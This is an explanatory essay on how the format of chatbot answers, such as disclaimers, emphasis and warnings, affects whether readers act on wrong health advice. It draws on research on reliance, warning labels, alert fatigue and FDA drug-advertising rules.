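# How the presentation of AI answers changes the harm done by their errors

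## How an error in an answer becomes harm

Chatbots and search engines now answer questions in finished prose, and some of the answers are wrong. The harm a wrong answer does depends partly on the error and partly on the answer's presentation format, meaning everything about how the answer appears except its factual claims: order, length, layout, emphasis, warnings, links and labels. A reader may catch a mistake in one format but miss it in another. Evidence on the size of that difference comes from drug advertising, where regulators have long set rules for displaying risks, such as the US requirement of "fair balance" between risks and benefits. It also comes from psychological studies of how people read warnings and labels, and from more recent experiments on people reading AI answers and summaries.

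Health is the natural test case because mistakes there can injure people and because so many people ask AI about it. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of US adults used AI chatbots in June 2026. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), based on the same survey of 3,488 adults, reports that 34% of adults use them for health and a quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms. The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults consult AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT healthcare questions each day. The company's weekly figure, which also includes wellness questions, is over 230 million (Fortune, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become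 a hub*, 2026).

### One wrong answer in two formats

Suppose a man with a toothache asks a chatbot how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) an adult may take in a day, and the chatbot answers 6 grams. The usual limit is 4 grams, and more can damage the liver. Consider two formats for this same false answer. In format A, the number is in bold on the first line, and a disclaimer that answers may be wrong sits behind a link marked "About this answer", much as Google has kept the health disclaimer in its AI Overviews behind a click. In format B, the number is in ordinary type, directly above the sentence "Check this figure against the packet before you take any."

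The man comes to harm only if the answer is wrong, he misses the error and believes the figure, he remembers it when the pain returns that night, and he takes the tablets. Presentation cannot change whether the answer is wrong, since the number is already 6 when somebody decides how to display it. It can affect every later step, including whether he takes the tablets. The line about the packet makes him more likely to notice the error, because the packet has the right number on it. Bold type may make the figure more convincing and easier to recall. A pharmacist's telephone number under the answer might change what he does even if he believes the answer. Once he has swallowed the tablets, the outcome depends on his liver, how many days he keeps taking them, and whether anyone intervenes.

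A format can change how often readers follow wrong answers through one large effect or several small ones along the chain. If a wrong answer has a 95% chance of getting past the reader at each of the four middle steps (noticing, believing, remembering, acting), readers end up following 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of wrong answers. Lowering that chance to 88% at every step reduces the total to 60%, and so does lowering it to 70% at just one step. An experiment that measures only whether people noticed a warning therefore leaves most of the chain unexamined.

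The chain is a simplification. People sometimes act on advice they half believe, and someone who reads the dose off the screen with the packet in hand doesn't need to remember it. People also often have a later chance to catch a mistake. In a March poll by KFF (2026), 58% of those who had used AI for advice on their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. But Kikuchi and colleagues' survey found that 15% of US adults use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor at all. If a chatbot wrongly says there is no need and they follow that advice, they won't see the doctor who might have corrected it.

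Readers tend to think they can spot errors themselves. In KFF's June poll, 56% of adults were confident they could tell whether health information from AI was true or false, as were 69% of people who use AI monthly. This confidence is weak evidence of skill, because frequent users may have learned to spot errors or may simply have noticed few.

### Two ways to go wrong

A format that makes readers more careful can also make them reject good advice. Crossing the quality of the answer with the reader's response gives four outcomes:

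| | Reader follows the answer | Reader rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Reader benefits | Underreliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Reader avoids the error |

Reliance here means acting on an AI answer or adopting it as one's own. Trust is an attitude, and a person who distrusts a chatbot may still follow its advice about a medicine because the pharmacy is closed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and argued that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

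Common measures of reliance can also fail to distinguish adopting an AI's errors from accepting its corrections. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two of these measures. The "switch fraction" is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's, and the "weight of advice" is how far they move towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale. If a new warning cuts the switch fraction by ten points, people might be adopting fewer errors or accepting fewer corrections, and it's impossible to tell which from the switch fraction alone.

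Most concern about AI answers is about overreliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people check what chatbots tell them, calls underreliance understudied and potentially just as harmful. Underreliance was the more frequent error in at least one setting. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) followed human teams who answered questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped by a correct AI answer, while wrong AI answers led them to abandon a correct answer of their own 1.7% of the time. The two percentages have different bases, so they do not give a simple ratio of mistakes. A team also has more opportunity to challenge an AI answer than a patient alone does.

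### When a more cautious format is worth it

Whether format B beats format A depends on how often the AI is wrong and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the error rate, H the average harm of following a wrong answer, and C the average cost of rejecting a right one. The expected loss per answer is then

p × (share of wrong answers followed) × H + (1 − p) × (share of right answers rejected) × C.

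Subtracting the loss under B from the loss under A gives the break-even condition. Format B is better if

**p × (fall in wrong answers followed) × H > (1 − p) × (fall in right answers followed) × C**

where each "fall" is the drop in the share from A to B.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Readers of format A follow 80% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones, while readers of format B follow 60% of the wrong answers and 80% of the right ones.

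| | Format A | Format B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that readers follow, of 100 | 80 | 60 | 20 fewer |
| Right answers that readers follow, of 900 | 810 | 720 | 90 fewer |

Format B prevents 20 followed errors but loses 90 good answers, so it is better only if H is more than 90 ÷ 20 = 4.5 times C. More good answers are lost than errors prevented because right answers are nine times as common, even though the percentage-point drop in the share followed is twice as large for wrong answers as for right ones. At an error rate of 2%, there would be 20 wrong answers and 980 right ones. B would then prevent 4 followed errors and lose 98 good answers, which would raise the threshold to 24.5.

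The bar is probably still low enough for the man with toothache. If he rejects a correct dose, he only has to check the packet or call a pharmacist, whereas following a wrong one could cause liver failure. But a woman whose face has drooped on one side might read, correctly, that she should call an ambulance. If a prominent warning leads her to wait instead, the harm from rejecting a correct answer (C) is as large as almost any harm from following a wrong one (H). The ratio between C and H depends on the question, so a single format for every health answer will be too cautious for some questions or too bold for others.

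The formula assumes that rejecting a wrong answer does no harm. That is true if the man then checks the packet, but not if he guesses a worse dose. If rejection leads to some average harm R, the formula should use H − R instead of H, which makes format B harder to justify. H should also be the average harm of only the errors that format B stops. If a warning helps readers catch misspelt drug names but not dangerous doses, H is small, however many errors they catch.

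### Caution and discrimination

Format B made the invented readers warier. It also made them slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is what discrimination means. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with picking out signals from noise, separates the two effects. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice. They treat following correct advice as a "hit" and following incorrect advice as a "false alarm", and compute the index

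d′ = z(share of right answers followed) − z(share of wrong answers followed).

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(90%) is 1.28. A d′ of zero means readers follow wrong answers as often as right ones. The d′ is 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44 for Format A and 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 for Format B.

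Readers' judgement improved less than the drop from 80% to 60% in wrong answers followed suggests. If readers had only become more cautious, with d′ still at 0.44, they would have followed about 66% of wrong answers while following 80% of right ones. So about 14 of the 20 points come from general caution and only 6 from better judgement. A format that led readers to follow 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones would have a d′ of 1.03. It would beat format A at any values of H and C, because readers would follow fewer wrong answers and just as many right ones. Designers of warnings should aim for that kind of improvement.

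Good discrimination between right and wrong advice seems hard to achieve. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people's own first judgement disagreed with the AI, they switched to its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.43, almost the same as for format A, although these people rejected most of the advice and the readers of format A accept most of it. The low acceptance rates probably do not apply to someone asking a chatbot about a symptom, because the people in these datasets had already formed an opinion and the AI systems were mainly classifiers. The weak discrimination may well apply, since someone asking a chatbot usually knows less.

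Interventions meant to improve appropriate reliance on AI have had mixed results. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported an improvement, five reported that reliance became less appropriate, and six found no explicit effect.

### How often current models are wrong

The break-even point depends heavily on p, so it would help to know its value. The best models of late 2026 are reliable on most simple questions when asked once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 short tasks that people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture or following an instruction about word order. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and the weakest on 68.7%. When a model had to be right on all 16 attempts, four at each of four close variants of a task, the average for the top five fell to 85.8%. A person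 who gets a good answer therefore has limited assurance that the model will answer a slightly different question correctly.

These are not health questions, and the researchers kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had failed, so the results give only a rough scale for p. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Such errors matter less for a typed question about a dose than for a photographed lab report, and 41% of AI health users told KFF in March that they had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes.

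Evidence from medicine itself looks worse, and it is older. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reported a test in which a fifth of the answers from five chatbots were "highly problematic". The article appeared in June, before the current generation of models, and "problematic" can cover faults that would not mislead anyone into a harmful act. If readers keep the invented habits from the worked example, the plausible range of error rates gives very different verdicts on format B:

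| Error rate | How many times C must H exceed for format B to win? |
|---|---|
| 31% (weakest model in *Humanity's First Exam*) | 1.1 |
| 20% | 2 |
| 10% | 4.5 |
| 4% | 12 |
| 2% | 24.5 |

Better models therefore weaken the case for making readers warier of all answers. But the remaining errors still matter. If 40 million people each asked one question a day and 2% of the answers were wrong, there would be 800,000 wrong answers a day. Readers may also check answers less often if they seldom find mistakes.

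The mistakes that remain can be hard to spot. In 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, like a 6 where a 4 should be. An AI judge found expressions of doubt or alternative answers in 39% of the failures by Anthropic's models, 14% of those by Google's and 7% of those by OpenAI's. A second judge found lower rates for all three companies, in the same order. Neither judge labelled the correct answers, so it is unclear whether the models hedge more when they are wrong. If they hedge just as often when they are right, the hedging would make readers warier without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

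## How people notice, understand and obey warnings

In format B, the sentence "Check this figure against the packet before you take any" appears directly under the wrong dose. This warning protects the man with toothache only if he looks at it, works out what to do, believes it matters to him and gets up to find the packet. Psychologists who study warnings have a standard model of this sequence, the Communication-Human Information Processing model (C-HIP), which Michael Wogalter of North Carolina State University and colleagues introduced in 1999. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) presents the model alongside two decades of experiments on product warnings.

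### The stages of a warning

The model starts with whoever issues the warning (the source) and the medium that carries it (the channel). The remaining stages take place in the recipient: attention, comprehension, attitudes and beliefs, motivation, and finally behavior. *Eye movements and brain oscillations to symbolic safety signs with different comprehensibility* explains that any stage can stop the warning from going further.

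US pharmacists often put small coloured stickers on pill bottles, next to the main white label. One common sticker reads "Do not consume alcohol while taking this medication". It can fail at every stage:

| Stage | What has to go right | How the alcohol sticker can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Someone credible issues the warning | The pharmacy leaves the sticker off, or the patient assumes it goes on every bottle |
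| Channel | The warning reaches the patient when it matters | The patient moves the pills to a weekly pillbox and throws the bottle away |
| Attention | The patient looks at it and reads it | She reads only the white label |
| Comprehension | She understands it | She thinks "alcohol" means spirits, and has a beer |
| Attitudes and beliefs | She accepts that the danger is real and applies to her | She has drunk wine with other pills and felt fine |
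| Motivation | Obeying seems worth the trouble | Her sister is getting married that evening |
| Behavior | She does what the warning requires | She means to refuse the wine but forgets during the toasts |

The model is useful mainly for working out why a warning failed. Larger type might help the patient who reads only the white label, but it won't help the one who read the sticker and didn't believe it.

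Wogalter and colleagues recommend that a warning have four parts: a signal word such as "danger", a description of the hazard, the likely consequence, and an instruction for avoiding the hazard. The alcohol sticker has only the instruction. A patient who doesn't know what alcohol would do with this drug has little to weigh against drinking at the wedding. In the experiments Wogalter and colleagues review, people who read an explicit consequence, such as "severe lung injury", saw the product as more dangerous and were more inclined to be careful than people who read that they "could be injured".

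### Whether people look

Many warnings fail because people don't notice them. In *Quantifying Age-Related Differences in Information Processing Behaviors When Viewing Prescription Drug Labels* (2012), Sundar, Becker and colleagues fitted 32 adults with an eye tracker and handed each of them five pharmacy bags, one at a time. Each bag held a bottle with a warning sticker, and the researchers asked them to do what they would normally do with a new prescription. Everyone looked at the white label, but only half looked at all five stickers, and 22% looked at none.

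Among participants in their twenties, 73% looked at every sticker, compared with 29% of those over 50, who were also taking more medicines. Participants later recognised about 58% of the stickers they had looked at and 15% of those they had not. After accounting for where people had looked, the researchers found no clear age difference in memory. The older participants seem to have missed the stickers rather than forgotten them, although 32 people is a small sample for ruling out a difference in memory.

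The usual advice for getting a warning noticed is to raise its salience, or how much it stands out from its surroundings. Wogalter and colleagues recommend large bold print, high contrast, colour, borders and pictures, and cite experiments supporting each. Yet when Sundar and colleagues tested warning stickers on bottles in five colour schemes, including black on red and black on white, none attracted more looks than the others. They suggest that someone holding a new bottle looks for particular information where she expects to find it, and so easily ignores a bright sticker elsewhere. The experiment could have missed a modest effect of colour, but the explanation is plausible, and it would also apply to someone scanning a chatbot's reply for a number.

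Drawing attention to one item can reduce attention to another. *Using change detection to objectively evaluate whether novel over-the-counter drug labels* describes two experiments on older adults in which highlighting generally drew attention to critical information on medicine packs. A warning on the front of the pack also attracted attention, but it slightly reduced attention to the active ingredients printed there. Michael Wolf, a health-literacy researcher at Northwestern University, says patients ignore longer sets of warnings and recommends no more than two on a bottle (*Researchers Simplify Prescription Bottle Warnings*, Feinberg School of Medicine, 2010). He also says many of the warnings in use have no scientific basis.

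### Repeating an instruction and carrying it out

Someone who reads a label carefully may still not know what to do. In an experiment published in 2006, Terry Davis of Louisiana State University and colleagues asked each of 395 patients to look at bottles of five common medicines and explain how to take them. They recruited the patients from the waiting rooms of three clinics that served mostly poor communities. According to *Patients Commonly Misunderstand Medication Instructions* (Lin, 2007), three doctors who knew nothing about the patients judged the answers, and a correct answer had to give the right dose, timing and length of treatment. Five more judges settled the 147 answers on which the doctors disagreed.

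The judges marked 374 of the 1,975 answers (19%) wrong. California Healthline's *Patient Safety* reports that 46% of patients misunderstood at least one of the five labels. So did 38% of those with "adequate" literacy, who read at ninth-grade level (roughly that of a 14-year-old) or above. The figure was 51% for patients with marginal literacy and 63% for those who read at sixth-grade level or below, according to MDedge's *Literacy Affects Drug Label Reading*.

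About half of the wrong answers contained the wrong dose. Patients often thought a child's dose of the antibiotic amoxicillin was a tablespoon instead of a teaspoon, which is three times the correct amount. Patients did best with the simplest label, "Take one tablet by mouth once each day", which 91% understood, and worst with the label for an antibiotic to be taken twice a day for seven days.

One of the bottles was a cough medicine labelled "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily". Davis and her colleagues asked the patients who had explained this instruction correctly to count out a day's supply, which is four tablets. Overall, 84% of patients could state the instruction, but fewer could both state it and count out the tablets: 80% of those with adequate literacy, 63% of those with marginal literacy and 35% of those with low literacy.

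The gap between stating the instruction and counting out the tablets was widest among the 75 patients with low literacy. Patient Care Online's *Drug Labels Spell Trouble for Patients* reports that 70.7% of them (53 people) stated the instruction correctly, but only 34.7% (26 people) counted out the right number of tablets. So about half of those who could repeat the instruction could not follow it. Their most common mistake was to count out two tablets.

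To obey the instruction "two tablets twice daily", a patient must multiply as well as read, so a study that only asked patients to repeat the label would have missed mistakes in the multiplication. Davis and her colleagues did not observe patients at home, so their results do not show how many took a wrong dose. Someone who already takes the cough medicine may know how to take it without the label, while someone who is ill and alone may do worse than they would with an interviewer in a clinic.

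### What better wording can do

One remedy is to do the arithmetic for the patient. Researchers showed ten instructions to 359 adults at clinics in Shreveport, Chicago and New York. The wording of the schedule made a large difference:

| How the label gave the schedule | Patients who understood |
|---|---|
| Parts of the day, such as morning | 89% |
| Exact clock times | 77% |
| Number of times a day | 61% |
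| Intervals in hours | 53% |

Fewer patients understood clock times than words like "morning", even though clock times are more precise. Wolf and colleagues based a standard set of instructions on the simpler approach of dividing the day into morning, noon, evening and bedtime. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality publishes the set in *Explicit and Standardized Prescription Medicine Instructions*.

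Plain wording helps with warnings as well. In a test described by Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine, Wolf's team showed nine warnings to 500 patients. The plain version changed "For external use only" to "Use only on your skin". Patients interpreted 80% of the standard warnings correctly, 91% of the plain ones and 92% of the plain ones with new icons. The icons added little overall but helped patients with low literacy. Some of the old pictures were nearly useless; Wolf said the pregnant woman on one common sticker looked like an olive. New pictures do not always help. In another test with 500 patients, adding a diagram to the plain dosing instructions made correct interpretations about 7% less likely.

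Davis, Wolf and colleagues (2006) found in *Low literacy impairs comprehension of prescription drug warning labels* that patients at every literacy level understood single-step warnings better than those with several steps. The 375 participants in *Health Literacy Level and Comprehension of Prescription and Nonprescription Drug Information* did not understand a fifth of the words on over-the-counter labels, and technical terms such as "cyanosis" gave them the most trouble.

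These tests measured what people understood when a researcher put a label in front of them, and the benefits are smaller in ordinary use. A trial in northern Virginia randomly assigned 845 patients with diabetes or high blood pressure to use bottles with standard or redesigned labels at home. The redesigned labels had larger type, more white space and the four-part daily schedule. After nine months, 86% of patients with the redesigned labels could describe how to take all their medicines correctly, compared with 77% of those with the standard ones. But pill counts showed that only 34% of the redesigned-label group and 28% of the standard-label group were taking their medicines as prescribed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

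The Virginia result has some weaknesses. Nearly half the patients had dropped out by the ninth month, and more than 90% of the prescriptions at the start were refills, so most patients already knew their routine. Patients with limited literacy seemed to take their pills more reliably with the new label, but the estimate for this group was very imprecise. A smaller trial, which *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* summarises, gave 76 hospital patients either the new schedule or standard instructions and found no significant overall benefit. Better wording can help patients who misunderstand their instructions, but it does little for those who skip pills because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness.

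### When a new format changed behavior

Smokers have usually seen the health warning on a cigarette pack many times, and nicotine gives them a strong reason to ignore it. Even so, Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, found that a more prominent format changed what some smokers did. They recruited 2,149 smokers in California and North Carolina, who brought their cigarettes to weekly appointments for four weeks so that staff could put labels on the packs. Half of the smokers, chosen at random, received a text warning on the side of the pack. The others received a picture of a harm caused by smoking, with text, across the top half of the front and back.

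During the four weeks, 40% of the smokers with picture warnings tried to quit, compared with 34% of those with text warnings (odds ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.54). An attempt counted if the smoker stopped for at least a day in order to quit. One more smoker tried to quit for every 17 who had pictures instead of text. At the end of the trial, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for at least a week.

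Besides the picture, the labels differed in size, position and wording, so the trial cannot show which change mattered. The smokers also reported their own attempts to quit and could see which label they had. But the comparison resembles the choice someone faces when designing a whole warning.

The result fits the stage model only loosely. Smokers in the two groups gave similar ratings of their own chance of harm, but the picture group's ratings should have been higher if a warning must change beliefs before it can change behavior. The picture group did feel more fear, think more about the harms and talk more with other people about quitting. A follow-up analysis, described in UNC's *Picture warnings on cigarette packs change behavior because they are upsetting*, attributes the effect to this kind of reaction. Smokers may already believe that cigarettes are dangerous and need a reminder at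 the right moment.

In a later trial, picture warnings on cigarette packs changed what smokers thought but not how much they smoked. Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions*, sold specially made packs to 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit. Some packs carried pictures of gangrene, throat cancer or a newborn baby, others were blank apart from the standard text warning, and the rest were ordinary US packs. After three months, smokers with the pictures rated their cigarettes as less enjoyable and thought about quitting more often than smokers with ordinary packs, but they smoked just as much.

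Two differences between the trials could explain their different results. Strong and colleagues chose people who did not want to quit, so lack of motivation was an obvious obstacle. Their trial was also much smaller, with about 115 people in each group. At that size, chance could produce a difference of some 12 percentage points in a yes-or-no outcome such as a quit attempt, twice the effect that Brewer and colleagues found. A reasonable interpretation is that a prominent warning leads a small share of people to act, mostly those already inclined to, and that a small trial will often miss the effect.

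### Warnings that people see too often

Brewer and colleagues' trial lasted four weeks, but people may live with a warning for years. Wogalter and colleagues conclude that each encounter with a warning makes a person less likely to notice it the next time, which is called habituation. Experience with a product has a similar effect, because someone who has often used it without injury sees less danger in it. A glance at a familiar label can still remind someone of the hazard, though. Changing a warning's appearance or wording can slow habituation. In one experiment that Wogalter and colleagues describe, people learned more about the hazards of alcohol from a rotating set of bottle labels than from a single label.

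Prescribing software interrupts doctors when an order might cause an allergic reaction, a harmful drug combination or an overdose, but they can usually dismiss the alert. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of these overrides were sensible. A doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs together for years, or may already have ordered the blood test that makes the combination safe. But a doctor who has correctly dismissed dozens of alerts may also dismiss one that warns of a serious risk.

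People seem less likely to accept alerts when they receive more of them and when the alerts are repeated. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of primary care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same appointment, and fell further as more of the reminders were repeats. This suggests that clinicians had grown tired of interruptions and had also learned that a repeated reminder was unlikely to contain anything new.

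Making alerts more informative may lead clinicians to override fewer of them. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, compared two hospitals with the same underlying list of dangerous drug combinations. One hospital's software displayed alerts differently according to their severity, and the other's displayed them all alike. Clinicians complied with 29% of moderately severe alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second, so they overrode most of these alerts even with grading. The researchers did not assign the systems at random, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap.

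### The same disclaimer under every AI answer

A disclaimer shown under every chatbot answer, such as "AI can make mistakes. Check important information," has much in common with a pharmacy warning sticker. It sits outside the place where readers expect to find the answer they came for. A regular user may see the same words thousands of times but will rarely notice a mistake in the answer above them.

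The wording also has the weaknesses that Wolf and Davis found in medicine labels. It leaves out what kind of mistake to expect and what could happen to someone who relies on one. "Check important information" looks like one step, but the reader has to decide what is important, find a reliable source, locate the relevant passage and compare it with the answer. The man with toothache could repeat the disclaimer word for word and still not think to look at the packet. If he trusts himself to spot errors, as most adults in KFF's poll did, he may also believe the disclaimer is meant for other people.

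The comparison with cigarettes is less close. A smoking warning applies to every cigarette in the pack, and obeying it does a smoker's health no harm. A disclaimer under every AI answer helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if they go on to check, and otherwise can only make them warier of both.

Obeying the disclaimer every time would also take a lot of time. Suppose that each check takes two minutes and always reveals an error if there is one. The reader would spend an average of 10 minutes per error found if 20% of answers were wrong, and 100 minutes if 2% were. That may be worthwhile for drug doses, but few people would do it for recipes or film trivia. As models improve, ignoring the disclaimer becomes more reasonable for most questions, and the habit may carry over to the few where it is dangerous.

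Prescribing alerts are a closer parallel to AI disclaimers because they too are often irrelevant to the case at hand. But an alert names the two drugs that might interact, and the doctor is trained to judge whether the danger applies to this patient. A general disclaimer doesn't specify what might be wrong, and a less expert reader is less able to work that out.

A chatbot has an advantage over a printed label because it can show a different warning with each answer, or none at all. It could reserve warnings for questions about doses, drug combinations and emergencies, and make them as specific as "Check this figure against the packet". The system would only have to identify the subject of the question, which is much easier than detecting an error in its own answer.

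## What drug advertising rules require and whether they work

US law requires a drug company to name the main risks of a drug in its advertisements, and it also controls how the company presents them. A general warning such as "medicines may have side effects" is not enough. Congress first required risk information in prescription drug advertisements in 1962, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the requirement, has added detail ever since. These rules show what a government can achieve by regulating the form of a warning as well as its content.

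### What an advertisement must include

Imagine a 60-second television advertisement for an arthritis pill. For 35 seconds, a grandmother whose hands used to ache prunes her roses and dances at a wedding. For the next 20 seconds, a narrator lists side effects, including stomach bleeding, while she plays with her grandchildren. A website address fills the last five seconds. Five legal concepts apply to the advertisement:

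| Concept | What it demands | In the arthritis advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Brief summary | An account of the drug's side effects, its effectiveness and who should not take it, generally covering every risk in the approved labelling | Missing, because it would run to pages |
| Major statement | The drug's most important risks | The narrator's list |
| Adequate provision | A route to the full labelling, if a broadcast advertisement leaves out the brief summary | The website address |
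| Fair balance | A comparable presentation of risks and benefits | 20 seconds of listed risks against 35 seconds of roses and dancing |
| Net impression | A true and non-misleading message from the advertisement as a whole | Whether viewers come away thinking the pill is harmless |

A magazine advertisement has to print the brief summary, which is why a page of small type often follows the picture. Television and radio advertisements can use adequate provision instead. This option dates from 1969 but became practical only in 1997, when the FDA explained that a company could send viewers to a website, a toll-free number, a print advertisement running at the same time, or a doctor. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' note *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026), this guidance made broadcast advertising to consumers commercially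 viable.

Fair balance depends on how prominently an advertisement presents a drug's risks, as well as what it says about them. The FDA's first advertising regulations, issued in 1963, required companies to put risks reasonably close to claims of effectiveness and give them "the same relative degree of prominence". The regulations listed typography, layout and contrast as factors in prominence. The agency now also considers where the risks appear in an advertisement and how the company frames them.

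An advertisement can meet all these demands and still mislead. Every sentence about the arthritis pill may be true, yet viewers may remember only the dancing. The preamble to the agency's most recent advertising rule, FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023), cites research in which some consumers thought companies could not advertise drugs with serious side effects. A viewer who believes this could also take the fact that the pill is advertised as evidence that it is safe. The FDA therefore considers what message an ordinary, reasonable consumer would take from the whole advertisement.

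The major statement and the advertisement as a whole must each pass separately, so a good net impression does not excuse a bad major statement. During the consultation on the 2023 rule, one commenter wanted the FDA to judge the major statement by the net impression of the whole advertisement. The agency refused because a company might then argue that clear statements elsewhere made up for a garbled list of risks.

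### The five standards of the 2023 rule

In 2007 Congress required companies to present the major statement in a "clear, conspicuous, and neutral manner" and told the FDA to define what that meant. The agency proposed standards in 2010 and issued the final rule in November 2023. Companies had until 20 November 2024 to comply. The rule leaves the content of the major statement alone and sets five standards for presenting it:

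1. The language is consumer-friendly and easy to understand.
2. The audio is at least as understandable as the audio in the rest of the advertisement, in volume, articulation and pacing.
3. On television, text shows the risks while the narrator speaks them. It can be a full transcript or just the key words, but it must use the narrator's own words and stay up for about as long as he is speaking them.
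4. The size, style, position and contrast of that text make it easy to read.
5. No sounds or images during the major statement are likely to interfere with understanding it.

In the arthritis advertisement, the narrator would have to say "stomach bleeding" instead of "gastrointestinal haemorrhage", without speeding up, while the words appeared on the screen. A loud wedding band or rapid cuts would probably have to be removed. The smiling grandchildren could stay, since the rule does not ban cheerful pictures during the list of risks.

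The second standard compares how clearly an advertisement presents a drug's risks with how clearly it presents the benefits. Companies already want viewers to understand the benefits, so they will make that part clear. The FDA therefore doesn't have to set a maximum speed or minimum volume for the risk information.

The FDA rejected several more precise proposals. Some commenters wanted a sixth-grade reading level, but the FDA replied that a necessary word such as "tuberculosis" could push a clear sentence over the limit. Another commenter wanted text at least 7% as large as the screen. The FDA answered that readability depends on size, typeface and contrast together, so smaller type can be readable against the right background. Leaving out these fixed limits avoids rejecting readable ads, but it also gives companies and regulators more to argue about.

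Commenters also disagreed about the word "neutral". Several warned that advertisements exaggerating a drug's risks can mislead as badly as those exaggerating its benefits, for instance by scaring patients off a drug they need. The FDA agreed that companies should neither overstate nor understate the risks. The commenters' worry resembles the concern about people relying too little on AI answers.

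The FDA estimated that the rule would cost about $31 million a year, or 0.7% of the $4.58 billion that companies spent on television drug advertisements in 2020. It did not quantify the benefits and described them only as helping consumers "notice, attend to, and understand" the risks. The agency therefore had reasons to expect better understanding but no estimate of how many injuries the rule would prevent.

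### The free-speech objection

Two commenters argued that the FDA was violating the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects advertising and other commercial speech. One said the government has no substantial interest in making drug advertisements disclose side effects, because nobody can obtain the drug without a prescription. The other objected to the requirement for on-screen text, arguing that the FDA would have to show that every advertisement without such text misled people. This commenter also suggested that dictating an advertisement's style before it appears might be a "prior restraint", meaning censorship in advance.

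The FDA replied that the Supreme Court has long accepted health and safety warnings. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can also make a seller disclose factual, uncontroversial information about a product if the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome. The agency argued that the major statement meets each condition:

- It is factual because the risks come from the drug's approved labelling, which rests on data that the company submitted and the FDA evaluated.
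- It is justified because patients make many decisions themselves, such as whether to see a doctor, fill a prescription or keep taking a drug.
- The burden is small because the company can still say what it likes in the rest of the advertisement and has considerable freedom in how it presents the risks.

The FDA added that the rule would also survive the stricter test in *Central Hudson* (1980). Under that test, a restriction on truthful advertising must directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary. The agency said the rule was not a prior restraint because companies do not need its permission before running an advertisement.

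The reply about patients' decisions is convincing. Someone who already takes the arthritis pill may see the advertisement months after her last appointment and only then connect the pill with a pain in her stomach, so the reminder can be useful even if her doctor warned her at the start. The argument about burden depends on the rule being modest, and would be harder to make for a requirement that took up most of an advertisement's running time.

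### What the experiments found

The FDA ran its own experiment on the format of the major statement, known as the Distraction Study and published as FDA's *Experimental Evaluation of the Impact of Distraction on Consumer Understanding* (2011). A planning document, *Experimental Evaluation of the Impact of Distraction*, set a target of 2,400 participants from an internet panel of 600,000 households. The researchers showed people versions of a television drug advertisement that differed in three ways:

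| What the researchers varied | What they expected | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Whether on-screen text repeated key words from the spoken risks | Matching text would affect understanding | People understood the risks better with the text, and understood the benefits as well as before |
| How positive the images were during the spoken risks | More positive images would reduce understanding | Understanding was lower with strongly positive images than with mildly positive ones, but the difference was not statistically significant |
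| Whether the images were consistent with the spoken risks | Inconsistent images would reduce understanding | No support for this |

The requirement for matching on-screen text is the best-supported part of the rule. A drug company that opposed it had submitted research from 2005 in which on-screen text made no consistent difference. The company later ran another study and found that text improved recall and understanding of the risks without reducing recall or understanding of the benefits. This finding deserves extra weight because it contradicts the company's earlier position. In that study, showing only key words worked as well as showing the full risk statement, so a few words such as "stomach bleeding" may be enough to produce most of the improvement.

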